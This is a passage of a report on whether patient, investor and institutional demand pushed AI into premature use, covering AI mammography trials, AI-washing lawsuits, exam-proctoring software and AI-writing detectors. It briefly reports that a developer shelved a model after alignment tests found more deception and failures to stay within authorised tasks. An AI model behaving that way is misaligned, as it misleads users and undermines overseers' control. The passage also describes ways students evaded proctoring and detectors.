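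Americans have become less open to AI in their care as they have grown more familiar with it. In Ohio State's polls, the share who were open to it fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain a 10-point fall, since the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points if both polls had the 2026 poll's margin of 3.5. Two polls cannot show why opinion changed or whether it is still falling. But hospitals adopted generative AI quickly over the same period, which is hard to explain if patients' wishes were driving adoption.

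Patients ask most clearly for information. In June 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults, and 72% said it was extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tell them about any use of AI in their care. About 81% wanted to know if AI analysed their scans, 72% if it took notes during an appointment, and 56% if it scheduled the appointment. Of those surveyed, 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI, and 63% wanted more say.

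Patients want to be told about AI, but Chen and Cui's experiment suggests that telling them may put them off. A manager who believes that patients dislike AI may therefore have an incentive to adopt it without telling them, especially for tasks they never see. The hospital would then be deploying AI early despite patients' wishes.

### Women who paid for an AI reading

Paying for a service is stronger evidence of demand than answering a question about it. The largest test of whether patients would pay for AI came from RadNet, a Los Angeles company that runs imaging centres. In 2023 it began offering women an AI reading of their screening mammogram for an extra $60, and it later cut the fee to $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. Insurance did not cover the AI.

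*Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography* reported on 747,604 women who had a screening mammogram at ten practices over 12 months. The women could pay out of pocket for a program in which FDA-cleared AI software reads the mammogram in addition to the usual radiologist, and an expert breast radiologist reviews the images if the two disagree. Over the year, 23% of the women enrolled, and the share reached 33% in the final month.

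Enrolment kept growing. *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, put it at 36% in December 2024. Radiology Business later reported RadNet's own estimate of about 40%, and MarketBeat, an investor site, reported 46% in March 2026, citing the company's finance chief.

So a large minority of women paid for this service, and most declined. The price may have put off some who liked the idea, and the cut to $40 may explain part of the growth. It is also unclear how much of the demand was for AI. The fee covered a closer review of the mammogram, including an expert's opinion when the first radiologist and the software disagreed. A woman worried about cancer might have paid as readily for a second radiologist without the software.

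RadNet designed the programme and set the price before it learned how many women would buy, so the women's payments cannot have caused the original launch. RadNet earned about $4 million from the programme in the first quarter of 2025, up from $3 million a year earlier. Two other imaging companies, Rayus and SimonMed, later brought in AI readings at $40 and $50, and SimonMed charged $90 for a version that also looked for signs of heart disease. They were probably responding to RadNet's sales, though the trade report does not establish that.

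### Why payers had more cancers found

Radiologists found 5.95 cancers per 1,000 women who enrolled and 4.15 per 1,000 who did not, a difference of 43%. The rate was higher among enrolled women at all ten practices. But women chose whether to pay, and some, such as those with a family history of breast cancer, had more reason to do so. The enrolled group may therefore have included more women with cancer, which would raise the detection rate even if the software did not help.

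In its release, RSNA credited AI with a 21% increase in detection and attributed the remaining 22 points to higher-risk women enrolling more often, but did not explain how the researchers separated the two. If AI did raise detection by 21%, radiologists would have found about 4.9 cancers per 1,000 enrolled women without it (5.95 ÷ 1.21). That is 0.8 more than among the women who declined, so the programme would have detected about one extra cancer per 1,000 enrolled women.

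The programme had drawbacks besides the fee. Practices called back 10.9% of enrolled women for more tests, compared with 8.8% of the others, a difference of about 21 women per 1,000. Some of the extra callbacks would have happened anyway because the enrolled women were at higher risk. Callbacks led to a cancer diagnosis more often among enrolled women (5.4% against 4.6%), but most were still false alarms. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

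The lead and senior researchers worked for DeepHealth, the RadNet subsidiary that makes the software, so the company had a stake in the result. They acknowledged the problem of self-selection and said that measuring the benefit would require controlled trials, but they did so after about 172,000 women had enrolled.

RadNet later published a larger comparison of nearly 209,000 women who had the AI-supported reading and nearly 371,000 who had the usual kind, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening*. DeepHealth said the results supported the product's effectiveness and held across racial and ethnic groups and levels of breast density. Including more women and more sites makes chance a less likely explanation, but it does not remove self-selection, because only random assignment would make the two groups alike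 in ways that nobody measured.

### What the trials tested

According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the Swedish trial MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by the start of 2026. MASAI's final results came out in January 2026, about three years after RadNet began charging for its service, so RadNet could have had at most the interim results at launch.

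The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, where the lead researcher works, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial's funders included the university and a cancer charity.

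*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women got a false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Fewer interval cancers suggests that screening missed less, so this outcome is closer to what matters to patients than the number of cancers screening finds, although the trial did not show whether fewer women died. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). AI support was non-inferior,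 meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

ecancer described this as a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening, which makes the finding sound firmer than it is. The rates correspond to about 82 women with an interval cancer in one group and 93 in the other. If AI made no difference at all, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The evidence is better that radiologists with AI support caught a larger share of cancers than the 73.8% caught in the comparison group, while correctly clearing the same share of healthy women, 98.5%, as epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reported. They also did 44% less screen reading.

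These are good results for AI in mammography, but MASAI did not test what RadNet sold. It tested Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

| | RadNet's paid programme | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Software | DeepHealth | Transpara |
| Reading without AI | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| What AI changed | Added a check, and an expert review if AI and the radiologist disagreed | Decided whether one or two radiologists read, and marked suspicious areas |
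| Who got AI | Women who chose to pay | Women picked at random |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 5.95 and 4.15 | 6.1 and 5.1 (interim) |
| Women called back, with and without AI | 10.9% and 8.8% | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim) |

American radiologists call back several times as many women as Swedish ones, so adding AI to an American reading could increase false alarms in a way that a Swedish trial would not reveal. But AI may also have more room to improve detection in the United States, because RadNet's programme adds checks to a single reading, while MASAI replaced some of the checks in a system that already had two readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screening examinations and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.01, with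 a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.07). An American woman whose mammogram is read by one radiologist and AI might therefore get something close to the European standard, but the studies did not test that directly.

Rayus chose Transpara for its $40 service, so its customers are buying the software that MASAI tested, though in a different health system. Software may need adjusting when it is used in a new place. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's software did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a mammogram because the new images differed from the stored ones. A clinic that didn't test the software locally could have missed this problem.

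Later research has suggested more uses for AI in screening but has not settled the question for RadNet's customers. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported a trial in which AI picked out women at high risk of cancer after a clear mammogram. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than five times lower rate of "early detection failure". The AI's role was limited to choosing whom to scan, since the MRI found the cancers. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, a UK study of 700,000 women at 30 sites was still testing in November 2026 whether software could replace the second radiologist.

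RadNet therefore launched its programme before there was evidence strong enough to show whether it helped. The risk was limited, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the usual way. But the older computer-aided detection software had also left radiologists in charge, and it had led to more callbacks without finding noticeably more cancers, so there was good reason to want a trial of its successor.

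The programme was also large enough for a randomised trial. RadNet could have picked 200,000 of the women it screens at random, given half of them the AI-supported reading free and withheld it from the other half. If AI raises detection by 21%, radiologists would have found roughly 520 cancers in the first group and 430 in the second, and a trial of that size would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a fee of $60 and 23% enrolment, the company would have lost about $2.8 million in sales, a little less than the programme earned in the first quarter of 2024. It would also have had to pay to run the trial. Demand made a trial more expensive, but it also meant there were enough women to finish one within a year.

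## Investors, company boards and financial firms, 2019 to 2026

RadNet could measure demand directly by counting the women who paid for an AI reading. Investors send a vaguer signal. They rarely use the product and can seldom check whether it works, so they respond mostly to what managers tell them in results calls, press releases and fundraising pitches. A company may be able to satisfy them by talking about AI without deploying any.

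### From a share price to a launch date

An invented bank shows how investors' enthusiasm could cut a test short:

1. A rival bank announces an AI loan adviser, and its shares rise.
2. Directors ask their own chief executive what the bank is doing about AI.
3. The chief executive tells investors that the bank will launch an adviser in June.
4. The developers finish late. Testing comes last in the schedule, so the delay uses up the weeks set aside for it.
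5. The bank launches in June anyway.

After the public promise, a delay loses the bank credibility with investors as well as some sales. The firm in the earlier illustration earned 10 a year and gained more from testing first only if a faulty product would cost it more than about 27. If missing a promised date costs the firm another 1.5, that threshold rises to about 32. If it costs 1.8 or more, testing first earns the firm nothing.

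On 19 May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini 3.5 Pro model would arrive in June, and he repeated the date on an investor call on 3 June. The model did not arrive that month, and on 16 July Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule. In October a shareholder sued Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026), the complaint alleges that executives hid disappointing training results, but no court has tested this claim.

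Google reached the third step and then missed its own deadline, so a public promise does not always force a launch. Still, the lawsuit shows that managers can be sued if they miss a date they have announced. They can avoid that risk by launching on time whatever the tests show, but it is easier to stop announcing dates.

### What executives report

IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted between February and April 2025. Of the executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value.

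The chief executives admitted to haste, but not to deploying AI before it was tested. The question was about "some technologies", which need not include AI, and about their value to the organisation, not whether they work safely. A bank can buy software without knowing whether it will pay off and still test it for a year before any customer sees it. "Falling behind" also refers to rivals, so the answer is evidence of demand here only if the chief executives feared that customers or investors would punish them for being late. IBM's summary does not separate that fear from others.

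IBM also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI and advice on using it. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the study's foreword that leaders who do not use AI are deciding "not to compete".

Only 37% of the chief executives agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. Since 64% admitted to investing early, at least 27% did so without endorsing speed over accuracy. Some may feel pushed into decisions they would rather take slowly, as in the race that Askell and colleagues described. Others may have wanted to sound prudent.

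The chief executives also said that only 16% of their AI initiatives had spread across the whole organisation, and that 25% had delivered the expected return. This fits Tewari's model, which predicts many pilots and few full launches when a technology improves quickly. If most of the money went into pilots, early investment may have exposed few customers to untested systems.

Pressure to use AI can also start inside a company. In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping platform Shopify, told staff that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation", according to Emerging Europe's *Plug and pray*. Managers who wanted to hire someone first had to show that software could not do the job. For employees, this was an order from management, regardless of what customers or shareholders had asked for.

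For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who had helped organisations introduce AI. Their accounts suggested that people who had worked with AI and met its limits had more realistic expectations of it and trusted it more, especially when colleagues shared what they learned. This is relevant to the illustration, in which an overconfident firm tests too little. Directors who know AI mainly from presentations are probably more optimistic than the staff who run it.

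Übellacker also reviews earlier research that found large firms mostly saw AI as a way to improve efficiency and quality, while small firms gave more weight to its marketing value. If that is right, the wish to look modern should be a stronger motive in smaller companies.

### What share prices reward

Investors seem to reward companies for talking about AI, at least for a while. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) compared what 721 listed US companies outside the technology sector said about AI with the staff they employed between 2016 and mid-2024. Li used a language model to find passages where managers described their own AI projects in the prepared part of each earnings call, and résumé data to calculate the share of each company's jobs that involved AI.

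Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff, but mainly because larger and richer companies did more of both. When Li compared each company with itself over time, more talk did not predict more AI staff, even two years later. In a poster on the study, Li counted 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company talked about its AI plans and then went two years without hiring anyone to work on AI.

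In the three days around a results call, shares rose about 0.2% more than expected for each standard deviation increase in talk about AI. Within a year, that gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff had no immediate effect on the share price, but it was associated with a gain of 9.3% after 12 months.

These are associations and could have other explanations. Managers may talk more about AI in a good quarter, and a company that is doing well can afford more specialists. But two of Li's results are harder to explain by coincidental good news. In results calls within a week of a sale of new shares, managers talked much more about AI without employing more AI staff, and share prices rose about seven times as much as usual in response to the talk. After the release of ChatGPT, AI talk also rose at companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from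 a higher share price, again with no matching rise in AI staff.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found a similar rise and fall among Chinese listed companies outside finance from 2018 to mid-2025. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most about AI rose after their announcements and fell back six to 12 months later. Long-term investors tended to notice the exaggeration and sell, while short-term investors bought shares in the companies making the strongest claims. Li likewise found that funds specialising in AI put more money into companies with AI staff and gave less weight to AI talk from companies without them. A board told that investors want AI may therefore be hearing mainly from those who plan to sell within months.

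These studies suggest that investor demand often leads companies to announce AI plans without building new systems, since an announcement costs less than a system and pays off sooner. In April 2026 shares in the shoe company Allbirds jumped by about 600% after it announced a move into AI, before there could be any results to check. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, compared the episode to "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating a product's environmental benefits.

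But Li's study left out AI that companies bought from others or built with them, which is how many hospitals get theirs. A bank that rushed a supplier's chatbot into service to please its shareholders would not have counted as acting on its words. Li can therefore show that talk about AI often leads to no in-house work, but not that it rarely leads to a hasty purchase.

Investors may also be rewarding companies less for merely mentioning AI. Emerging Europe reported that the data company FactSet found the term on a record 331 earnings calls between September and December 2025, six times the level before ChatGPT. Share prices rose less at companies that mentioned AI than at those that did not. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the two groups, but a claim that most companies make can hardly set any of them apart.

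Actual use has been much rarer. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) tried to separate use from hype using large US companies' annual reports, in which a false statement can bring legal penalties. By 2025, 11% of the companies had built AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% used it to make goods or deliver services. The combined share, 21%, was up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the deep users were technology companies.

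Among technology companies, AI adoption was higher at those with high stock market valuations relative to their assets, but there was no such link in other industries. We might expect one if enthusiastic investors were pushing banks, insurers and retailers into using AI. However, a high valuation is only a rough sign of investors' enthusiasm for AI, and the annual reports describe how deeply companies used AI but not how long they tested it first.

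Investors also influence unlisted companies. Start-ups need the next round of funding, and private-equity firms own some American hospitals. The evidence on listed device makers is unclear because they account for most recalls of AI devices but also sell far more units.

### Products that did not exist or did not work

Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, distinguishes firms that falsely claim to use AI from firms that overstate what a real system can do or hide its known failures. Only the second group can have deployed AI too early. The best-known financial cases mostly involve AI that was missing or did not work, so they are weaker evidence of premature deployment than they first appear.

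In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, settled its first two cases over false AI claims by investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, told the public from 2019 to 2023 that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and promised expert AI-driven forecasts. The SEC found these claims false too. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

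Delphia changed its marketing practices and hired two outside compliance firms to fix the problem, Thomson Reuters reported, but it kept making some false statements about its use of client data until August 2023.

Both firms evidently believed that clients wanted AI, since they had little other reason to say falsely that they used it. This is good evidence for the first half of the claim, that managers notice demand for AI and act on it. But these firms responded with advertising, and the SEC did not accuse either of advising clients with an untested AI system.

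Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed purchases on any shopping website "without human intervention". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to their announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app automated "effectively zero percent" of purchases, and hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Prosecutors say these claims helped Saniger raise more than $40 million. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), on a parallel civil case, gives the figure as over $42 million.

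Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the system never completed purchases reliably. Saniger allegedly knew this from an internal dashboard that tracked the automation rate. He allegedly restricted access to the dashboard and told staff to keep the rate secret. *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and had investors' orders moved to the front of the queue so that the service would look seamless.

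On this account, Nate did measure its system but hid the result, and the contractors kept most shoppers from depending on software that did not work. Investors bore the loss. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 Quinn Emanuel called the case the first over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The criminal court had set its next status conference for 5 November 2026.

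Kubient, an advertising technology company, comes closer to the claim that demand leads firms to skip testing, because it allegedly made up a test result that it needed to raise money. It sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. When Kubient first offered its shares to the public, its documents stated that KAI prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data to support this. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, which prosecutors described as accounting fraud, and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

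Quinn Emanuel points out that such cases long predate the AI boom. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million by promising an analyser that could run many tests on a few drops of blood, but the device could run only a few tests. Stimwave allegedly sold a nerve-stimulation device with a component that was a non-functioning piece of plastic. Companies face the same temptation whenever investors are excited about a technology they cannot inspect.

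### Shareholders in court

Securities class actions are lawsuits on behalf of investors who say that false or missing information led them to pay too much for shares. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted the AI-related cases and sorted them by what the company did with AI.

| AI-related class actions filed in US federal courts | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
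|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Only about a company's use of AI | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The number of cases has risen quickly, but the growth came from cases about companies that develop AI, make hardware for it or run data centres, not companies that merely use it. If investor pressure were pushing ordinary firms into disastrous launches that hurt their share prices, the number of cases in the second row should have grown as well.

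This is only a rough check. Lawyers usually sue after a share price has fallen, so the figures leave out harm to customers that never affected the price. The figures also give more weight to large companies. AI-related suits were 13% of the main type of filing in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 73% of the market value that companies lost when the truth allegedly came out ($385 billion of $529 billion).

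Using a broader definition, the consultancy CRA (2026) counted 87 class actions between 2021 and the first quarter of 2026 that alleged false or misleading statements about AI. Most made several AI-related allegations. CRA also found that AI cases were more likely than other securities suits to include claims under Section 11, the law that covers documents for selling new shares. That fits Li's finding that AI talk rises just before a share sale. But Cornerstone found a Section 11 claim in only one of the 15 cases from the first half of 2026.

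Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) estimated that AI-related suits made up roughly 8% of securities class actions in 2025. It grouped their allegations by theme, including AI washing and failure to disclose the risks of AI. Allegations of undisclosed risk are closer to premature deployment than allegations of AI washing, because the system exists and may be in use.

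In June 2026 a police and fire pension fund sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled investors about its Copilot AI tools (Romero, 2026, *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI*). The complaint concerns the gap between Microsoft's pitch and its results. Even a successful suit would be weak evidence about whether Copilot was ready, because a product can sell badly after careful testing.

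The lending platform Upstart faced a class action in California over its statements about AI. In Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits*, lawyers at Akerman cited the case as a reason for companies to make sure oversight keeps pace with the technology. If boards follow that advice, shareholder lawsuits may lead to more testing. The lawsuits could also lead companies to say less about AI while using it just as much.

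### Savings that customers did not ask for

By contrast, one lawsuit by investors accuses CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance group, of concealing how far its profits depended on AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of the case but let the investors pursue the claim that CVS told "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*.

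If the allegation is true, CVS used AI to make money and kept quiet about it. A company that mainly wanted to satisfy investors' demand for AI would have advertised the system, and customers who did not know about it could not have asked for it. The likelier motive is profit, and shareholders would press for that even if AI were unfashionable.

IBM gave a similar reason for a tool used by its own staff. Emerging Europe reported that its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said an AI agent called AskHR had taken over the work of a few hundred personnel staff. IBM's total headcount still rose, because it spent the savings on programmers and salespeople. In IBM's survey, 65% of chief executives said they chose uses of AI based on expected return.

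Yet executives can exaggerate AI's part in cutting costs. The Daily Upside reported that Resume.org, a job-search site, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers, and 59% admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing money trouble. The article also cited an estimate by the research firm Forrester that AI and automation eliminated fewer than 100,000 jobs in 2025. A bank's statement that AI has replaced some of its staff may also be aimed at investors, so it is poor evidence that a new system has taken over the work.

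### A launch that tests stopped

At least one AI developer held back a model in 2026 because of its test results. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

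OpenAI gave up a planned launch, but it did not go long without a new model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI might have found a longer wait harder to accept. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. One reported case is not enough to establish how often developers launch a model despite poor test results.

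OpenAI's tests also came earlier than the tests this report is mainly about. They can stop a model from reaching the market, but they cannot show whether a bank's loan adviser built on that model gives the bank's customers sound advice. The bank has to test that itself, and its directors may be less patient than OpenAI was.

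## Exam monitoring, writing detectors and chatbots in education, 2020 to 2026

Most universities and school districts have no shareholders, so they seldom adopt AI because of a share price. Demand for exam-monitoring software, writing detectors and chatbots came mainly from administrators and teachers.

### Watching exams from a distance

When the pandemic closed lecture halls in March 2020, universities found it easier to move their teaching online than their exams, because students at home could look up answers or phone a friend. Degrees lose most of their value if people don't trust the marks, so many universities turned to remote monitoring software, which records students through the webcam and microphone, tracks what they do on the computer and flags behaviour that looks suspicious.

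This was real demand from the institutions that bought the software. But Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, described the mood among computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands as "overwhelmingly negative".

Proctorio, the product they studied, gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It tracks keystrokes, noise, eye movements and leaving the room, among other things, and compares each student with the rest of the group. The teacher decides how much each behaviour counts. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education, had recommended Proctorio and two other systems after a review that looked at privacy. Twente had tried two other monitoring tools in 2016 and 2017 and found many ways around both. Bergmans and colleagues found no other research on how well these products detect cheating.

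Researchers published a test of the exam-monitoring software Proctorio in 2021. Thirty paid volunteers sat an exam written for the experiment, on a course they had already taken. The researchers asked six of them to cheat, using methods the students devised themselves. Five others acted nervous but worked honestly, to see whether that would trigger false alarms, and the remaining 19 took the exam as usual. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one of them and wrongly suspected one honest student.

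Several cheaters ran a virtual machine, a simulated second computer inside their own, and searched the web there. The researchers then adjusted Proctorio's settings to try to expose each cheater, which no real examiner could do because it requires knowing who cheated. They still could not expose three of the six. Reviewers also used the software's score to decide how closely to watch, which weakened the human check. They watched a recording in full if its score was above 30 and only sampled it if the score was 20 or less, so a cheater who evaded the software also got the least attention from staff.

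Six cheaters are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Software that catches 40% of cheaters would miss all six about 5% of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the result rules out a high detection rate but not quite one around 40%. The cheaters were also computer science students who could swap ideas, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. Other students might be easier to catch, although an earlier informal trial had suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect cheat sheets either.

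Bergmans and colleagues compared the software to a placebo, because most volunteers believed it would prevent cheating. It can still be useful if that belief deters people. In one study they reviewed, scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20% on average after monitoring began in 2018, which suggests that some students had been cheating and stopped, though anxiety about being watched may explain part of such falls. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* found no convincing sign that students on a Dutch economics programme cheated more in monitored online exams than in exam halls.

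A Proctorio spokesperson cited three studies with larger samples in response to the Twente test, but Motherboard pointed out that none was a controlled experiment. Tilburg University, also in the Netherlands, used Proctorio for real exams. By the end of an academic year, those exams had led to 3,000 official reports and a general pardon, according to Univers' *Three thousand official reports and a general pardon*. Tilburg kept the software despite fierce criticism.

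Twente's exam halls had closed too, but the university decided early on not to rely on proctoring software and used the experiment to inform its later debate about adopting Proctorio. The closures therefore made haste likely but not unavoidable. They probably shortened testing elsewhere, since a university that spent a year on a trial would have needed another way to examine its students in the meantime. But universities wanted a replacement for exam halls, and they would have been just as eager for a product that did the job without AI.

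### A writing detector that arrived with the plagiarism checker

Students' own use of AI set off the next wave of deployment. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* cited a BestColleges survey in which half of college students agreed that using AI tools on schoolwork was cheating or plagiarism, and about one in five used them anyway.

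On 13 February 2023 Turnitin (2023), which already sold software that checks the originality of student work, announced a detector for AI-written text. In the company's own lab, the detector identified 97% of text written by ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3, and wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100 texts written by people. It went live seven weeks later, on 4 April.

Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, said educators had told the company that accurate detection was "their first priority right now", according to eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023). A supplier has a reason to say this, but it is easy to believe of teachers who had just seen ChatGPT write a passable essay. Caren said teachers wanted to detect AI "with very high certainty", and a detector that is often wrong does not meet that demand.

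Demand and vendor push are hard to separate here. Baylor University, in *AI Detection Added to Turnitin* (2023), told its instructors that Turnitin was activating its AI detector inside a product the university already used, and would keep it available until December. Instructors, but not students, could see the results. The university did not have to make a purchase, the point when a buyer would normally ask for evidence.

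Universities shared what they knew about the limits of Turnitin's AI detector. Guidance from the University of Southern California (USC) described it as a preview of a tool still in development and said Turnitin had trained it only on text from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and their variants. USC also put the false-positive rate at "at least 1%", while Turnitin had said it was less than 1%. The Australian National University's *AI writing detection now available in Turnitin* warned that Turnitin had not published how much AI text its detector missed.

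Turnitin found one fault in its AI detector only after launch. The detector processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). In that data, false positives were more common when the detector judged less than 20% of a text to be AI-written, so the company added an asterisk to those scores. This episode fits Gans's argument for learning through use well, because Turnitin was monitoring the results and corrected the display. But until then instructors had been reading the low scores without a warning, and any students they wrongly suspected were harmed before the correction.

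### Who the detectors accused

In the same month as Turnitin's launch, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) published an independent test of seven other widely used detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran the detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

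The likely cause is that many detectors measure perplexity, which is roughly how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Chatbots tend to produce predictable text, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. People writing in a second language often rely on common words and phrases, which makes their text predictable too.

Liang and colleagues checked this by changing the essays' vocabulary. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with more native-like word choices, the average share that detectors flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. Students could therefore avoid suspicion by using AI to polish essays they had written themselves. They could also avoid detection when AI had written the whole essay. For 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT, the best detection rate fell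 from 100% to 13% after one further instruction to use more literary language.

The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model. Liang and colleagues did not test Turnitin's product, so their 61% is not a direct measure of its error rate. But it does show that an error rate measured on one group of writers can be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Hospitals had the same problem when they used Epic's sepsis model on their own patients.

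Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 written by AI and 900 by students. At Turnitin's stated detection rate of 97%, the detector flags 97 of the AI essays. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags nine honest essays, so nine of the 106 accused students, about 8%, are innocent. If the rate is 5%, it flags 45 honest essays, and 45 of the 142 accused students, about 32%, are innocent.

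The share of flagged students who are innocent rises when the detector catches fewer of the guilty. The second row of the table uses the 26% detection rate that ANU quoted for OpenAI's detector, and the third uses the 13% that Liang and colleagues found for rewritten text.

| AI essays the detector catches | Innocent among the accused, 1% false positives | Innocent among the accused, 5% false positives |
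|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 9 of 106 (8%) | 45 of 142 (32%) |
| 26 of 100 | 9 of 35 (26%) | 45 of 71 (63%) |
| 13 of 100 | 9 of 22 (41%) | 45 of 58 (78%) |

The mix of essays matters as much. If AI wrote 20 of the 1,000 essays, about a third of the accused students would be innocent, even with 97% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. If AI wrote 100 and the 900 honest essays came from writers like those in the TOEFL sample, a detector with a 61% false-positive rate would accuse about 550 innocent students and 97 guilty ones.

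Turnitin itself said that a flag is not proof that a student used AI, EdWeek Market Brief reported. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because a detector gives a percentage that neither the teacher nor the student can check, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the source the student copied. A careful teacher would have to treat the score only as a reason to look for other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay.

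Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors to assess students, especially non-native writers. Some universities switched their detectors off, but Turnitin's *Anniversary and number of papers reviewed sheds new light on data* (2024) reported that its detector checked more than 200 million papers in its first year and classified about 3% as at least 80% AI-written. Those are the detector's own classifications, so they do not show how many students used AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later brought cases over the marketing claims of Workado, which sold a detector, and Evolv, which sold weapons scanners to schools.

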